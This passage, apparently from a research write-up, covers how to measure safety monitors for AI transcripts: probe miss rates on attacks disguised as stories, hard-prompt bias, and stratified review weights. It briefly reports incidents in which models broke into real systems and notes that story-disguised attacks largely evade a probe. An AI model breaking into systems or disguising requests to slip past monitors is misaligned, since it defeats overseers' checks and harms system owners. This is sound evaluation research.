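Red-team data, which testers or models write to defeat a detector, has a different bias. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests but 42.5% of those that a language model had disguised as stories. If a tenth of real attacks were disguised this way and the rest were short requests, the probe would miss 12%. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss 39%. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate the miss rate for the mixture they expect.

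Difficult prompts can also misrepresent which behaviour is more common. GPT-5.4 responded unsafely to 16.9% of OpenAI's hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. Williams and colleagues measured production rates of 0.014% and 0.11%, respectively. The hard prompts overstated the rate about 1,200 times for violence and 60 times for sexual content. This reversed their order, so no single factor could convert the hard-prompt rates into production rates. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of seven of 13 large changes between successive models, while replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted 12.

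Stratified review avoids much of this guesswork because the developer knows how likely each transcript was to enter the sample. In the running example, reviewers could read 200 random flagged transcripts and 800 random unflagged ones. Each reviewed transcript then stands for the number in its group divided by the number reviewed:

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed | Harmful ones found, on average | Weight | Weighted total |
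|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 565 | 200 | 24.8 | 2.8 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 9,435 | 800 | 2.5 | 11.8 | 30 |

Without the weights, the sample gives a prevalence of 2.7% and a supervisor recall of 91%. With them, it gives the correct values of 1% and 70%. The standard error of the weighted prevalence estimate is about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 transcripts chosen entirely at random.

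Recall remains hard to measure because the estimate depends on the two or three harmful transcripts that reviewers can expect to find among the 800 unflagged ones. Each counts as almost 12 harmful transcripts in the estimate, and about 8% of the time the reviewers would find none and report a recall of 100%. Sampling more heavily from the unflagged transcripts that the student scores as more likely to be harmful would help, as long as the weights account for the uneven sampling.

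Reweighting can't correct for data that the sample leaves out entirely. Anthropic's first search for incidents in which its models broke into real systems missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set only after coming across the transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Even when nothing is left out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Williams and colleagues propose, as future work, oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling.

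### An experiment that separates threshold from ranking

The effect of a wrong share on a weak-to-strong student is testable with existing methods. The experiment would keep one test set, one supervisor and one student model throughout, and vary two things independently: the real share of positives in the training data and the share that the confidence loss assumes. With the supervisor's error rates from the running example and α = 0.75, the formula for the average prediction gives:

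| Prevalence in training | Assumed share 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.9% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 40.4% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 38.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 38.8% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The experiment is worth running because the formula doesn't cover how the student ranks transcripts. If assuming the wrong share only moves the threshold, recall at a 1% false-positive rate should stay the same across each row while the average prediction changes. If recall falls as the assumed share moves away from the real one, the wrong share has also changed what the student learned. With a test set of 500 harmful and 10,000 harmless transcripts, a recall near 37% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

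Removing positives to lower the prevalence could distort the result, because it also leaves the student fewer examples of harm. One version should therefore keep 100 positives throughout and add negatives, up to 99,900 of them. Setting the hardening threshold over a small batch could also distort the result, so the code must set it over the whole dataset. Each row also needs a run without the confidence loss, to show how much of any change comes from the weak labels alone.

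Researchers have run parts of this design. Canavan and colleagues varied the training prevalence without a weak supervisor. Tyagi and Heimersheim varied the number of negatives but used correct labels. Assran and colleagues compared assumed shares in image models that learned without labels. Burns and colleagues tested the confidence loss, mainly on balanced data. The missing experiment is to train a student with a weak supervisor and a confidence loss at several prevalences, using several assumed shares.
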